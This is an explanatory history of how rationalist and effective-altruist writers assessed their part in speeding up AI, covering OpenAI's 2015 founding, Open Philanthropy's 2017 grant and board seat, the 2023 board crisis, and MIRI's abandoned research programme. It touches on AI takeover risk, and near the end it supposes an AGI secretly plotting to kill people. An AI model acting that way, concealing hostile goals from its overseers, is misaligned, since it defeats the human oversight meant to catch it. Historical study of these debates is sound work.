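# How rationalist writers came to judge their own part in speeding up AI

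## Yudkowsky's verdict on the founding of OpenAI, 2015 onward

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer who has warned for more than twenty years that advanced AI could kill everyone. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which came to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity want. From about 2006 a network of writers and readers, the rationalists, grew up around his blog posts and later the forum LessWrong. It overlaps in people and money with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation. Many people in both groups fear artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that would match people at most intellectual work. Some of them have since concluded that their own community helped to start, staff or fund the companies now trying to build it.

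One of those companies is OpenAI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others launched it in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory that would develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Yudkowsky came to regard the launch as a catastrophe. His judgement is uncomfortable for his own circle, because the founders thought they were responding to the danger he had spent more than a decade describing, and they asked people who worked on it for advice.

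### A rival to Google

Much of the founders' correspondence became public through a lawsuit between Musk and Altman. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, presents it in chronological order, beginning on 25 May 2015. That day Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he would rather someone other than Google did it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation.

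Google was the worry because it owned DeepMind, a London laboratory. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had met Peter Thiel, who became one of its first investors, through Yudkowsky. Musk gave a more personal explanation when he testified in April 2026 in his suit against OpenAI. He said the company essentially came out of a discussion with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. According to Fortune (2026), he traced the entire story of OpenAI to that insult. Musk has an interest in telling the story this way, since he accuses OpenAI of betraying its mission. But his private emails from the time are similarly personal. In February 2016 he told Brockman that DeepMind was causing him extreme mental stress and that its victory would be really bad news. In another email that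 month, which OpenAI later published, he guessed that DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%.

By late June 2015 Altman planned for the laboratory to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", which he called the distributed version of the future and the one that seemed safest. He said safety should be "a first-class requirement". He proposed that five people govern the technology: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of effective altruist causes.

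About a month later, Brockman attended a dinner in Menlo Park, and his *My path to OpenAI* gives the fullest account of it. He had just left the payments company Stripe and wanted to work on what he called safe human-level AI. The other guests were Altman, Musk, Sutskever, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and a few others. Amodei, Olah and Christiano all became leading safety researchers at OpenAI, and all had left by 2021. Brockman recalls that the guests discussed what kind of organisation could best make AI beneficial. They decided that it must be a nonprofit, so that no other incentive would dilute the mission, and that it must work at the cutting edge of research. Working at the cutting edge meant hiring the best AI researchers in the world, which they concluded was "not obviously impossible".

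Nothing in Brockman's account suggests that anyone at the table argued against building a second leading laboratory. The question was what sort to build.

In November Altman proposed a safeguard, a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. The researchers' contracts would refer to the rule. Musk wanted the announcement to promise a billion dollars because he thought a hundred million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In his draft of the opening paragraphs, he described the philosophy as spreading AI technology as broadly as possible, as an extension of all individual human wills. Altman shortened this but kept the idea that AI should not be in the hands of the few.

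The first well-known rationalist objection reached OpenAI's founders within weeks. On 17 December Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, published "Should AI Be Open?". On 2 January 2016 Hassabis, a competitor whose motives are easy to suspect, sent Musk the link and warned that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk. The sender's name is blacked out in the earlier release of the email, but Internal Tech Emails (2026) prints the trial exhibit without the redaction. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He understood the argument well, which was that if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, and progress at the end is very fast, then publishing everything helps whoever is unscrupulous and has the most hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AI.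 He wrote that it was fine not to share the science, even though sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup".

The founders had encountered the objection and privately agreed with much of it, but in public they kept arguing for openness. When a fact-checker at Wired asked Brockman about it that March, he drafted a reply saying that many about equally capable agents could keep any one bad actor in check, though he conceded that it might not always be best to share a dangerous technology immediately.

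### The charge of 2021

Yudkowsky's best-known statement on the founding of OpenAI comes from a 2021 Twitter thread about Musk and how much social standing billionaires deserve. Yudkowsky wrote that nothing Musk had done could count for much next to the way the OpenAI launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". He extended this judgment to everyone who took part, writing that the net impact of their lives was their contribution to the launch, "plus a rounding error".

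Yudkowsky's argument was roughly that Musk broke a "nascent spirit of cooperation" that had existed before the launch among the few people who took advanced AI seriously. Musk did this by making the subject a question of who would own the AI, and by spreading the idea that everyone should have their own. Once people accept that idea, a developer who wants to go slowly or keep a dangerous result quiet looks like someone trying to hoard AI, and others hurry to get theirs. The race leaves less time to find out how to make such a system safe for anybody, which on Yudkowsky's view is the one thing that matters. If nobody knows how to control the system, giving every household a copy only spreads the danger.

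His real disagreement with the founders is over that last premise. Altman and Brockman were afraid of a powerful AI in the wrong hands, and distributing it is a sensible answer to that fear. Yudkowsky thinks no one can handle such an AI safely yet.

Yudkowsky's line about rounding errors sounds like abuse, and one reader assumed he was at least half joking. Participants in the LessWrong discussion *How to think about and deal with OpenAI* took it more literally and asked whether he meant that founding one AI company outweighs private spaceflight and self-driving cars. Someone answered that from his perspective it obviously does, because neither rockets nor cars much change the likelihood that humanity survives, and nearly all the value he sees in the future depends on that.

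The emails support the part of the charge about framing. Altman and Musk both wrote the distribution of AI into the launch announcement as its philosophy, and Musk told the new staff that they were outmanned and outgunned but had right on their side. There is much less evidence for the "spirit of cooperation". Altman was already planning to beat Google in May 2015, seven months before the launch, and on the eve of the announcement he heard that DeepMind was about to make massive counteroffers to everyone OpenAI had recruited. DeepMind and the safety researchers may well have cooperated, but Musk and Page plainly did not. The person who opened the LessWrong discussion asked for a more detailed story of how this spirit had decayed, and another participant asked what kind of cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have trashed, but nobody described it. A third doubted that cooperation would have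 fared any better over those six years without OpenAI.

What the critics of OpenAI offered there was an account of the damage, which can stand without the lost harmony. One of them put it in three parts:

- OpenAI had made it respectable to demand that researchers publish everything, and this pressure would make it harder for a laboratory to be cautious when the stakes were highest.
- There were now two world-leading AGI laboratories, and two are a lot harder to coordinate than one.
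- OpenAI had published its scaling laws (the regular way in which language models improve as they grow) and the techniques behind its GPT models, and this drew in investment and new competitors and so shortened timelines, the expected wait until AGI.

The same writer conceded that most of this would presumably have happened eventually, but OpenAI made it happen faster. The writer also thought the result would have been about as bad, or slightly worse, if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind. On this reading, the harm lies in adding a competitor, and the competitor's name and character hardly matter.

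Participants also disputed the mechanism. One argued that DeepMind had far more resources, so if large language models do lead to AGI and DeepMind had been the first to show it, the world would have had less time between learning what AGI looks like and having it. Another compared openness to the inspection rules in the nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia, arguing that a laboratory that knows where its rivals stand can pause and work on alignment, while one that is guessing will rush. The critic answered that leading laboratories can tell each other things without telling the world, and that public release creates more competitors to keep track of. This seems right for model weights and detailed methods, but it is less clear for how far along each laboratory is, which is most of what an inspection regime needs.

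By then OpenAI had become less open, roughly as Sutskever had foreseen. A supporter of open-source AI complained that marketing was the only thing the company still gave away. The reply was that the damage was already done, because the new entrants had read the papers.

### The day he lost hope

In later interviews Yudkowsky has described the launch less as an offence by Musk and more as the moment when he gave up on humanity's better judgement. He told this story on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless in February 2023. There had been a conference on what to do about the looming risk of AI disaster, and what came out of it was OpenAI, which he considered basically the worst possible response. People had worried that a secret elite would get AI, when the trouble was that nobody knew how to build it safely, and so their remedy was to open and accelerate everything. He said that he cried late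 at night in 2015, and then went back to fighting until he had run out of avenues. (The description fits the meeting on AI risk that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which Musk attended.)

The story leaves out much of what happened between the conference in January and the launch in December, including Altman's emails, Musk's quarrel with Page and the dinner. In his first email, Altman reasoned that AI could not be stopped and that Google was ahead. The conference may still have mattered because it drew the attention of someone as rich as Musk to the danger.

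In 2025 Yudkowsky gave a shorter version on Ezra Klein's podcast. *Will AI save us or destroy us?*, Markowitz's newsletter piece for Big Think, quotes his remark about the day OpenAI launched: "That was the day I realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive this." This describes his own state of mind and is a weaker claim than the one in his 2021 thread, which said that the launch itself ruined the odds. He could have lost hope on seeing how powerful people responded to a warning without believing that this response decided the outcome.

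### An inference about the whole movement

Later in 2021 an essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, asked readers why they were not freaking out about OpenAI. If Yudkowsky was right, the essayist argued, his verdict covered more people than Musk and the other founders. Anyone who had helped popularise AI safety had contributed slightly to the climate in which OpenAI was founded, and the harm was so large that even this small share would outweigh all the good the movement had done. The essayist supported this by quoting Alexander Berger, co-chief executive of the effective altruist funder Open Philanthropy. Berger had passed on the physicist Michael Nielsen's suggestion that one of the biggest effects of the movement's concern about AI was to cause the creation of DeepMind and OpenAI. Berger did not say that Nielsen was right or that the effect was clearly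 bad, but he said he had not seen the community grapple with it.

The essay then listed what a worried community might do: stop giving OpenAI money (Open Philanthropy had pledged $30 million in 2017), stop recommending its non-safety jobs, organise Microsoft's employees against the partnership, or have other laboratories refuse to hire people who stayed. The essayist claimed only to be asking why nobody was advocating these steps, not to be advocating them.

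Does the inference follow? Suppose the launch lowered humanity's chance of survival by *h* percentage points. Let *s* be the probability that the launch would not have happened without the AI safety movement, and let *g* be the number of points by which everything else the movement did raised the chance of survival. The conclusion holds if

*s* × *h* > *g*.

In an invented example, if the launch did 10 points of harm and *s* is one in ten, the movement is responsible for one point of harm, and the conclusion is true only if all its research, teaching and advice did less than one point of good. Yudkowsky asserts in his thread that *h* is large but does not address *s* or *g*.

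The sum is easy for Musk, because on Yudkowsky's view rockets and cars contribute next to nothing to survival, so *g* is about zero. The movement's work was aimed at survival, so its *g* needs a separate estimate. Yudkowsky's later pessimism implies a low one. TIME (2023) reports that by April 2022 he was putting humanity's chance of survival at 0%, and someone who believes that can hardly credit the movement with having gained much. But the same pessimism limits *h*, because OpenAI's launch could not have taken ten points from a chance that was already near zero. The argument therefore holds only if humanity still had a substantial chance of survival in 2015.

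A commenter found another gap. Yudkowsky had complained about how Musk behaved when he created OpenAI, and the essay treated this as a complaint about raising awareness. These are different complaints, because Musk could have heard the same warnings and funded quiet research, or nothing at all. The crux is whether someone who spreads a warning is responsible for what a listener does with it, and the thread doesn't address that. The essayist's broader worry still stands, since *s* is surely above zero. A commenter on the *OpenAI Email Archives* notes that Musk and Altman had both read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that brought the case for AI risk to a wide public, and that each met Bostrom at least once in 2015. That makes some influence likely, but it doesn't show that the founders wouldn't have started OpenAI otherwise, since Google's lead was a motive by itself.

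### The replies

The most common reply in 2021 was that the founders were trying to reduce the risk. One LessWrong participant wrote that the founders saw AI as the most important near-term issue for humanity and started OpenAI to do something about it. The participant granted that this motive didn't settle whether the effect was good or bad, but thought it was probably good. OpenAI was the only organisation they knew of that was explicitly dedicated to safety and also advanced the technology, and they argued that safety research without technical work can lose touch with practice. Others pointed to Christiano's years on the alignment team. Critics answered that such people could probably have found work at DeepMind, so their presence at OpenAI was little evidence of whether it needed to exist.

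The verdict then depends largely on what the launch is compared with. Another LessWrong commenter thought the field, with OpenAI and DeepMind in the lead, had turned out far better than they had expected ten years before, since AGI might have come from finance or from companies with no interest in the danger. Yudkowsky compares the launch with a world in which the leading people cooperated, but it looks lucky compared with one where Facebook or a hedge fund got there first.

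ChatGPT made a new defence of OpenAI possible. The LessWrong post *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) judged the company a net positive for reducing existential risk, mainly because its useful and visibly fallible products let the public discuss AI in concrete terms. Yudkowsky's own experience lends this some support. He told TIME that when he began giving interviews in 2023 he had expected to be a tiny voice shouting into the void, "and people listened instead". He could hardly have weighed this benefit in 2021. It would still have to be weighed against the competitors and money that the same products attracted.

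Many replies debated whether to have the argument in public at all, rather than its substance. Some said that OpenAI's cooperation was valuable, that Musk might become one of the largest private funders of AI research, and that a public scolding could make both harden their positions. If it did, one commenter observed, Yudkowsky would have contributed to OpenAI's success, like the people he was describing. Another participant thought that people needed to reason in the open, having once trusted a "benevolent conspiracy" to know which conversations were safe but no longer believing in one. An employee who had been at OpenAI for more than five years agreed, and admitted to having felt discomfort and anxiety countless times over whether the company was increasing existential risk. A researcher who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019 said that so few insiders spoke because those with a negative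 impression felt both constrained and conflicted.

### His own share

On 3 February 2023 Altman tweeted that he thought Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. He said Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when few respectable people took the idea seriously, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023), which reproduces the tweet, interpreted it as a retort to a critic. Later that month Altman posted a selfie with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, which suggests that relations between the two men were not too bad.

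Altman's claim about DeepMind matches the introduction to Thiel, but the evidence for his claim about OpenAI is mainly his own word. Neither the founders' emails of 2015 nor Brockman's account of the dinner mentions Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky may have shaped the decision through people who had read him, which emails would not show, and Altman was in a position to know. But Altman also stood to gain from the claim, because it makes his most prominent accuser partly responsible for OpenAI.

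If Altman is right that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI, then Yudkowsky's 2021 condemnation of everybody "involved with OpenAI's launch" would seem to include himself. In that thread, though, he writes as a witness to what Musk did. On Bankless he describes himself as having hoped for better and wept. In his 2023 TED talk, according to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he said that he had spent two decades "trying and failing to end up anywhere but here". He was admitting that his efforts did not work, but he does not say in any of these passages whether they helped to bring about OpenAI, and he does not respond to Altman's claim.

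Some of Yudkowsky's readers remember otherwise. One LessWrong commenter wrote that, by Yudkowsky's own admission, his main accomplishment was getting a ton of people interested in AI and helping OpenAI and DeepMind come into existence, which made the situation dramatically worse by his standards. Another vaguely remembered him saying things like that, but the closest example they could recall was a tweet to the effect that everyone had been getting along until Elon Musk blew it all up.

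## Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI and the doubts about it

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy announced that it would give OpenAI $30 million over three years, in yearly payments of $10 million that OpenAI could spend as it saw fit. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, chose grants on behalf of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. As part of the deal, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work.

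Yudkowsky's verdict on OpenAI's launch implicated the wider movement only through the warnings that the founders had read. The grant implicated it more directly, because a funder that wanted to reduce the danger from AI gave money and lent its reputation to an organisation that was trying to build AI.

### Buying a say

Open Philanthropy (2017) said openly that it cared more about the partnership with OpenAI than about what the money would buy. It saw only a few organisations in industry that were explicitly working toward transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did), advancing the state of the art, and employing top researchers. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. If such AI arrived within twenty years, it reasoned, OpenAI would quite likely matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also argued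 that nobody can plan well for events ten years off, so the best preparation was to be close to the people who would make the decisions.

The page's argument depends on the premise that OpenAI would go ahead with or without the grant, though the page never states it. If the project existed only because of the grant, funding it to gain a board seat would be a strange way to make it safer.

Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and push for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy had disagreed with the launch announcement's emphasis on distributing AI broadly, and it listed Scott Alexander's "Should AI Be Open?" among its sources. But OpenAI had since published more cautious material, and Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. It expected to review the partnership informally each year and in more depth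 after three years, asking whether its involvement had changed anything OpenAI did.

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support and a partnership, so OpenAI did not have to spend the $30 million on safety.

At the end of the grant page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading organisations largely on the views of its technical advisers. It didn't say which advisers, and most people in the field would probably have named DeepMind too, but at least two of its technical advisers worked for OpenAI, which received the grant.

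### Hoffman's objections

The best-known criticism came within weeks from Benjamin Hoffman, a rationalist blogger who had once shared a house with Christiano. In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, he considered the case in which OpenAI's research does lead toward superintelligence. He argued that DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work. With a credible rival close behind, both teams had a reason to skip safety steps, because each trusted itself more than the other. He added that OpenAI's published results help further rivals catch up.

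Hoffman thought it more likely that the research wouldn't lead there. In that case, OpenAI was drawing money, talent and attention away from groups such as MIRI that worked on the long-run problem, and doing so in the name of safety. It was also taking some of Karnofsky's own time. Hoffman reported finding no one in the AI risk community who would say, as their own opinion, that OpenAI as conceived was a good idea.

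Christiano replied in the comments, speaking only for himself. He granted that more groups are harder to coordinate than fewer, but thought Hoffman greatly overstated the difficulty, and that one more well-intentioned group was nearly as likely to help as to harm. He asked what Hoffman would have done in Musk's position if he believed that Google and DeepMind were likely to act destructively, and whether he would have left AI development to them and hoped for the best. Another commenter pointed out that Google Brain and the AI laboratories at Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all predated OpenAI, so the race had never been between only two groups. A third commenter thought AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had done far more than OpenAI to start an arms race in Asia.

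The case Hoffman thought likelier looks weak now, because OpenAI's research led directly to the most capable systems of the next decade. His other case looks much better, but most of it is an argument against OpenAI's existence rather than against the grant, and OpenAI was already more than a year old when the grant arrived.

His second essay, *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman, 2017), argued that OpenAI must have been getting something besides money in return for the seat, most obviously an endorsement. Some people thought the seat a bargain, because OpenAI had announced a billion dollars in pledges and $30 million looked like only 3% of its endowment. Hoffman reasoned that if the sum meant so little to OpenAI, it must have had another reason to offer the seat. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants together. A newcomer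 deciding a year later where to work or give would see the movement's default funder backing OpenAI alongside MIRI, with no public criticism from either, and would infer a consensus.

Commenters complained that Hoffman treated everything as social manoeuvring, and asked what evidence there was that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement when it already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted. One also pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars had been pledged but not necessarily received. Hoffman answered that if the grant was in fact a large share of OpenAI's money, his first objection applied, because the grant materially enlarged an organisation he thought was increasing the risk.

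The commenter was right about the billion. By 2019 OpenAI had raised about $130 million in donations. If that total includes the whole grant, Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter of it. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses. Its total expenses that year were therefore about $32 million, and a $10 million instalment would have covered almost a third of them. So the money mattered, and Hoffman's first objection applies to the grant more than his second does.

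His fear that alignment groups would go short of money is harder to support. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records that the funder awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years that October. Although this was an eighth of what OpenAI got, Open Philanthropy had hardly abandoned MIRI.

In a comment on Hoffman's first essay, the mathematician and blogger Sarah Constantin wrote that Open Philanthropy's largest grant ever had gone to the employer of two of Karnofsky's friends and housemates, and that "from the outside, this looks like nepotism." She later added that finding a candidate through friends was fine if some impersonal test followed. She saw no such test here, because the grant page did not compare OpenAI with other recipients. She also predicted that the results would be hard to account for in public, since all of the good influence would happen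 in private.

### What the seat achieved

Someone familiar with the funder's side of the deal later wrote, in an online discussion among effective altruists, that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The writer was unsure what they could legally share. Another participant recalled hearing from an Open Philanthropy staff member that the board seat had led to good changes, which a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing. This account is second-hand, and outsiders can't check it. Open Philanthropy set itself questions for the three-year review, but no public answers to them have turned up.

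While Karnofsky was on OpenAI's board, the company set up a for-profit arm in 2019, took a billion dollars from Microsoft and released access to GPT-3. He may have led OpenAI to take each step more carefully than it otherwise would have, but he did not stop them, and perhaps did not want to.

Simon Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a New York Times report of an earlier attempt to remove Altman, in which the scientist who left to form Anthropic (evidently Dario Amodei) went to the board with other researchers, then left OpenAI when the attempt failed. Karnofsky was a director at the time, and by then Amodei's brother-in-law. If the report is right, the people at OpenAI who were closest to Open Philanthropy sought help from a board on which it had a seat, and were not given it. It is not known how Karnofsky acted.

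Karnofsky resigned from OpenAI's board in the autumn of 2021 because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined that September. The day after Altman's removal, John Loeber reconstructed the board's membership from archived web pages and tax filings in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. He infers that Karnofsky picked Toner to replace him, and calls her seat "bought-and-paid-for". A reader pointed out that the deal had covered only three years and had long expired, so Karnofsky could have nominated Toner but not forced her onto the board, and she could not have passed the seat on.

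Three of the board's nine directors left in 2023, and the rest could not agree on replacements. On 17 November four of the remaining six (Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever) dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Staff revolted, Sutskever changed his mind, and Altman returned within days. Toner and McCauley left the board.

The board's dismissal of Altman was only loosely the influence that Open Philanthropy had paid for, since the deal had expired. But it was the hardest test the theory behind the grant has had, and the theory held up badly. The directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, but employees and investors could undo their decision. Information was also a problem. In May 2024, in what Hetzner (2024) called her first extensive remarks on the affair, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty. She said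 that he had withheld information from the board for years, and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, has since given some support to the charge. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting...* (Dupré, 2026) describes her video deposition for Musk's lawsuit, in which she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony is about what Altman told a colleague, not the board, but a director trying to oversee safety would have depended on the same kind of assurance.

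Outsiders disagree sharply about whether the grant did more good than harm. One participant in the online discussions thought it was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made, and said they would gladly accept a 0.001% faster AI race if it made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. A critic replied that even a 0.1% faster race might outweigh that 5%, but admitted to being so uncertain that the opposite might be true. The defender conceded that the true acceleration was much larger than 0.001%, but attributed it more to people than to money. They estimated that effective altruists who worked at OpenAI had brought advanced AI closer by six months to three years. Most of them would have worked there without the grant. To the extent that the grant did encourage them, it did the harm Hoffman had warned of, in which an endorsement sends people to the wrong place.

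The day after Altman's dismissal, another participant warned that Altman might start a new laboratory that cared less about safety, or might return and remove the safety-minded directors, which is roughly what happened.

### What the funder says

Karnofsky discussed the grant on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023, ten months before the board dismissed Altman. He agreed that faster progress is bad because it leaves less time to prepare, but he did not accept that OpenAI was a negative force, a question he called highly debatable. He said OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than whatever company would have been doing similar things in its place. He also thought the grant should be judged separately from OpenAI itself, since much of its purpose was to let Open Philanthropy take part in early decisions. His overall verdict is garbled in the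 published transcript, which has him saying that he doesn't look back on the grant as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". Some readers have taken this as doubt, but the wording is too muddled to show whether he regretted the grant or was proud of it.

The funder's fullest defence about the money comes from the person who described Karnofsky's role on the board. The writer refers to the funder as "we", had gone back through correspondence from 2016, and mentions having been a director of the AI company Vicarious. These details fit Moskovitz, who had invested in Vicarious, but the identification is an inference. The writer gave effectively no weight to the idea that OpenAI would not have started without the grant, and thought that if Open Philanthropy had declined, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and become a for-profit sooner, or its other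 backers would have given more. By this account, Altman's attitude had been that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join and that it was no problem if it didn't. The writer even hoped that Open Philanthropy's involvement had slowed things down.

One sceptic replied with a model. Picture research as drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing an impressive result. If OpenAI had $100 million from others, its chance of at least one success was

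1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%,

and another $30 million raised this to about 73%. If the founders' whole billion was really available, success was all but certain anyway and the grant added almost nothing. The funder's side took roughly the latter view, and added that investors pay for smaller milestones and a good story, as they had at Vicarious. That is plausible for a laboratory with OpenAI's founders. It also means that the grant bought little beyond the seat, and so the defence rests on benefits that nobody has been able to describe.

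Karnofsky, Moskovitz and Open Philanthropy, under either its old or new name, do not appear to have publicly expressed regret about the grant. Alexander Berger came closest in 2021, when he remarked on the movement's possible part in creating the laboratories, but he was talking about the effect of spreading the warnings. Toner's public complaints are about Altman's conduct, and she does not appear to have said whether Open Philanthropy should have made the grant.

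## MIRI's failed research programme and "Death with Dignity", 2017–2022

While Open Philanthropy was trying to influence AI from a seat on OpenAI's board, MIRI was working on the technical problem. In the 2000s it had planned to build the first safe AI itself. By 2017 it thought someone else would probably build the first AGI, and it hoped to work out in time how that could go well.

MIRI's staff reasoned backwards from the result they wanted. They thought humanity would need a long, stable period to decide what kind of future it wants. Before that, somebody would have to end the period in which any careless developer could cause a catastrophe. They thought the most likely way to do this was for one project to build and use an AGI with only the abilities needed for a small set of science and engineering tasks. The project would need strong secrecy, a commitment to the common good, a thorough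 understanding of its own system, and a technical lead long enough to spend a lot of time on safety. MIRI knew of no project that met these conditions. It planned to look for kinds of AI that people could understand thoroughly enough, and to share what it learned with leading developers, with whom it said it was generally on good terms.

The plan needed a laboratory that was both careful and far ahead. This probably helps to explain why the founding of OpenAI upset Yudkowsky so much, since every strong new competitor shrinks the front runner's lead.

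### Private by default

MIRI announced in *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) that it was starting to explore new research directions alongside its older mathematical work. Its executive director, Nate Soares, described them in *2018 Update* (2018). Modern AI systems come from gradient descent, which adjusts a huge collection of numbers a little at a time until the system performs well, whether or not anyone understands the result. Soares wrote that MIRI wanted an alternative that would be just as general but transparent from the start. He didn't expect it to be faster or cheaper, or to recognize pictures of cats any time soon.

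Soares wanted "deconfusion", which he explained as being able to think about a subject without continually talking nonsense by accident. His example was infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation, but students today can avoid that confusion by learning the coherent concepts that later mathematicians worked out. Soares thought that nobody yet had such concepts for "optimisation" or for "aiming" an AI at a task. He was hopeful about finding them, and wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon."

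In the same post he announced that MIRI would keep most of its research private. It would release results only when someone explicitly decided to, usually because they saw a specific benefit for safety.

Part of the reason was a fear of helping capabilities work, meaning research that makes AI more powerful rather than safer. Soares explained this fear with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, which guarantees that the error is no larger than the user assumed. It doesn't make computers faster, so nobody could use it to speed up AI. Probability theory can't recognise a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. MIRI ought to spread its insights as widely as possible if they resembled interval arithmetic, but publishing them might bring dangerous AI nearer if they resembled probability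 theory. Soares didn't think anyone could tell in advance which it would be.

Soares also had more ordinary reasons for keeping the research private. MIRI's researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't checked, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would be shared outside. Few outsiders seemed to get much from the institute's half-formed thoughts anyway. Soares also expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, would get less criticism from other scientists, and would give donors less to judge it by. On balance, he still predicted that privacy would speed up the work.

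MIRI sincerely feared helping capabilities work, and had done so since before the policy. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member whom Soares quotes, recalled that the institute had "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction, its theory for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, wasn't dangerous before releasing it. She added that the theory contained no practical engineering. Soares conceded that the worry mattered less if AGI was near, because MIRI's ideas would then have no time to change how people built it.

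But the policy guarded only against harm from releasing theorems. Soares listed "today's understanding that AI accident risk is important" among the institute's successes. Altman and Musk had acquired some version of that understanding by 2015 and responded by starting a laboratory, which the policy would not have prevented.

### The programme ends

In *2018 in Review* (2019), MIRI called 2018 a great year and reported that it was still hiring. By December 2019 it felt it was making steady progress but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), by MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, included a statement from Soares that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put it more mildly, saying that the institute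 had made less concrete progress than it expected and was scaling the work back.

Soares didn't know why the programme had failed. MIRI might have carried out the research badly, the subject might be very hard, or the underlying theory might have been wrong. Part of the trouble was that the research was moving too slowly. Soares thought alignment had a deadline, so he considered slow research worth abandoning even if it might eventually have succeeded. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the programme. The older mathematical work continued.

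MIRI's research programme doesn't seem to have failed for lack of money. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, partly because of the pandemic, and had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy alone. It felt well enough supported to skip its usual winter fundraiser.

Soares said that even after the failure, MIRI's leaders remained quite pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from others. Outsiders couldn't judge MIRI's private research in the same way, because they knew only its general aim. MIRI didn't describe the experiments or say where they had got stuck, so another group could have repeated them without knowing it. In 2018 Soares had listed the loss of outside feedback as a drawback of privacy, but not that the field would learn so little from a failure.

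### The conversations of late 2021

In November 2021 MIRI began to publish long written discussions between Yudkowsky and other people in the field, some of them anonymous. One participant asked how Yudkowsky would reassign the researchers within their influence if he were dictator. He first said he didn't know. The situation looked "incredibly grim" to him, and he saw no way out through hard work alone. He recommended preparing for a miracle, by which he meant some way his picture of the problem would turn out to be wrong in humanity's favour. Since nobody could know what the miracle would be, he thought preparing for it probably looked like "trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", where the mainline was the future he expected.

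Yudkowsky was as harsh about the field as about its prospects. He thought almost everyone was failing to engage with the hard problems and choosing projects they knew would succeed and produce a publishable paper, which in his view ruled out real research from the start. He made partial exceptions for Paul Christiano and Chris Olah, both guests at the 2015 dinner from which OpenAI grew. He said Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that hardly anyone else was trying to have any, and that with ten more people like him something might go right. Olah was trying to understand what happens inside neural networks, but Yudkowsky expected this work to yield far too little, far too late. He thought researchers would find an interesting pattern in layer 47 and still not know whether the AGI was plotting to kill them.

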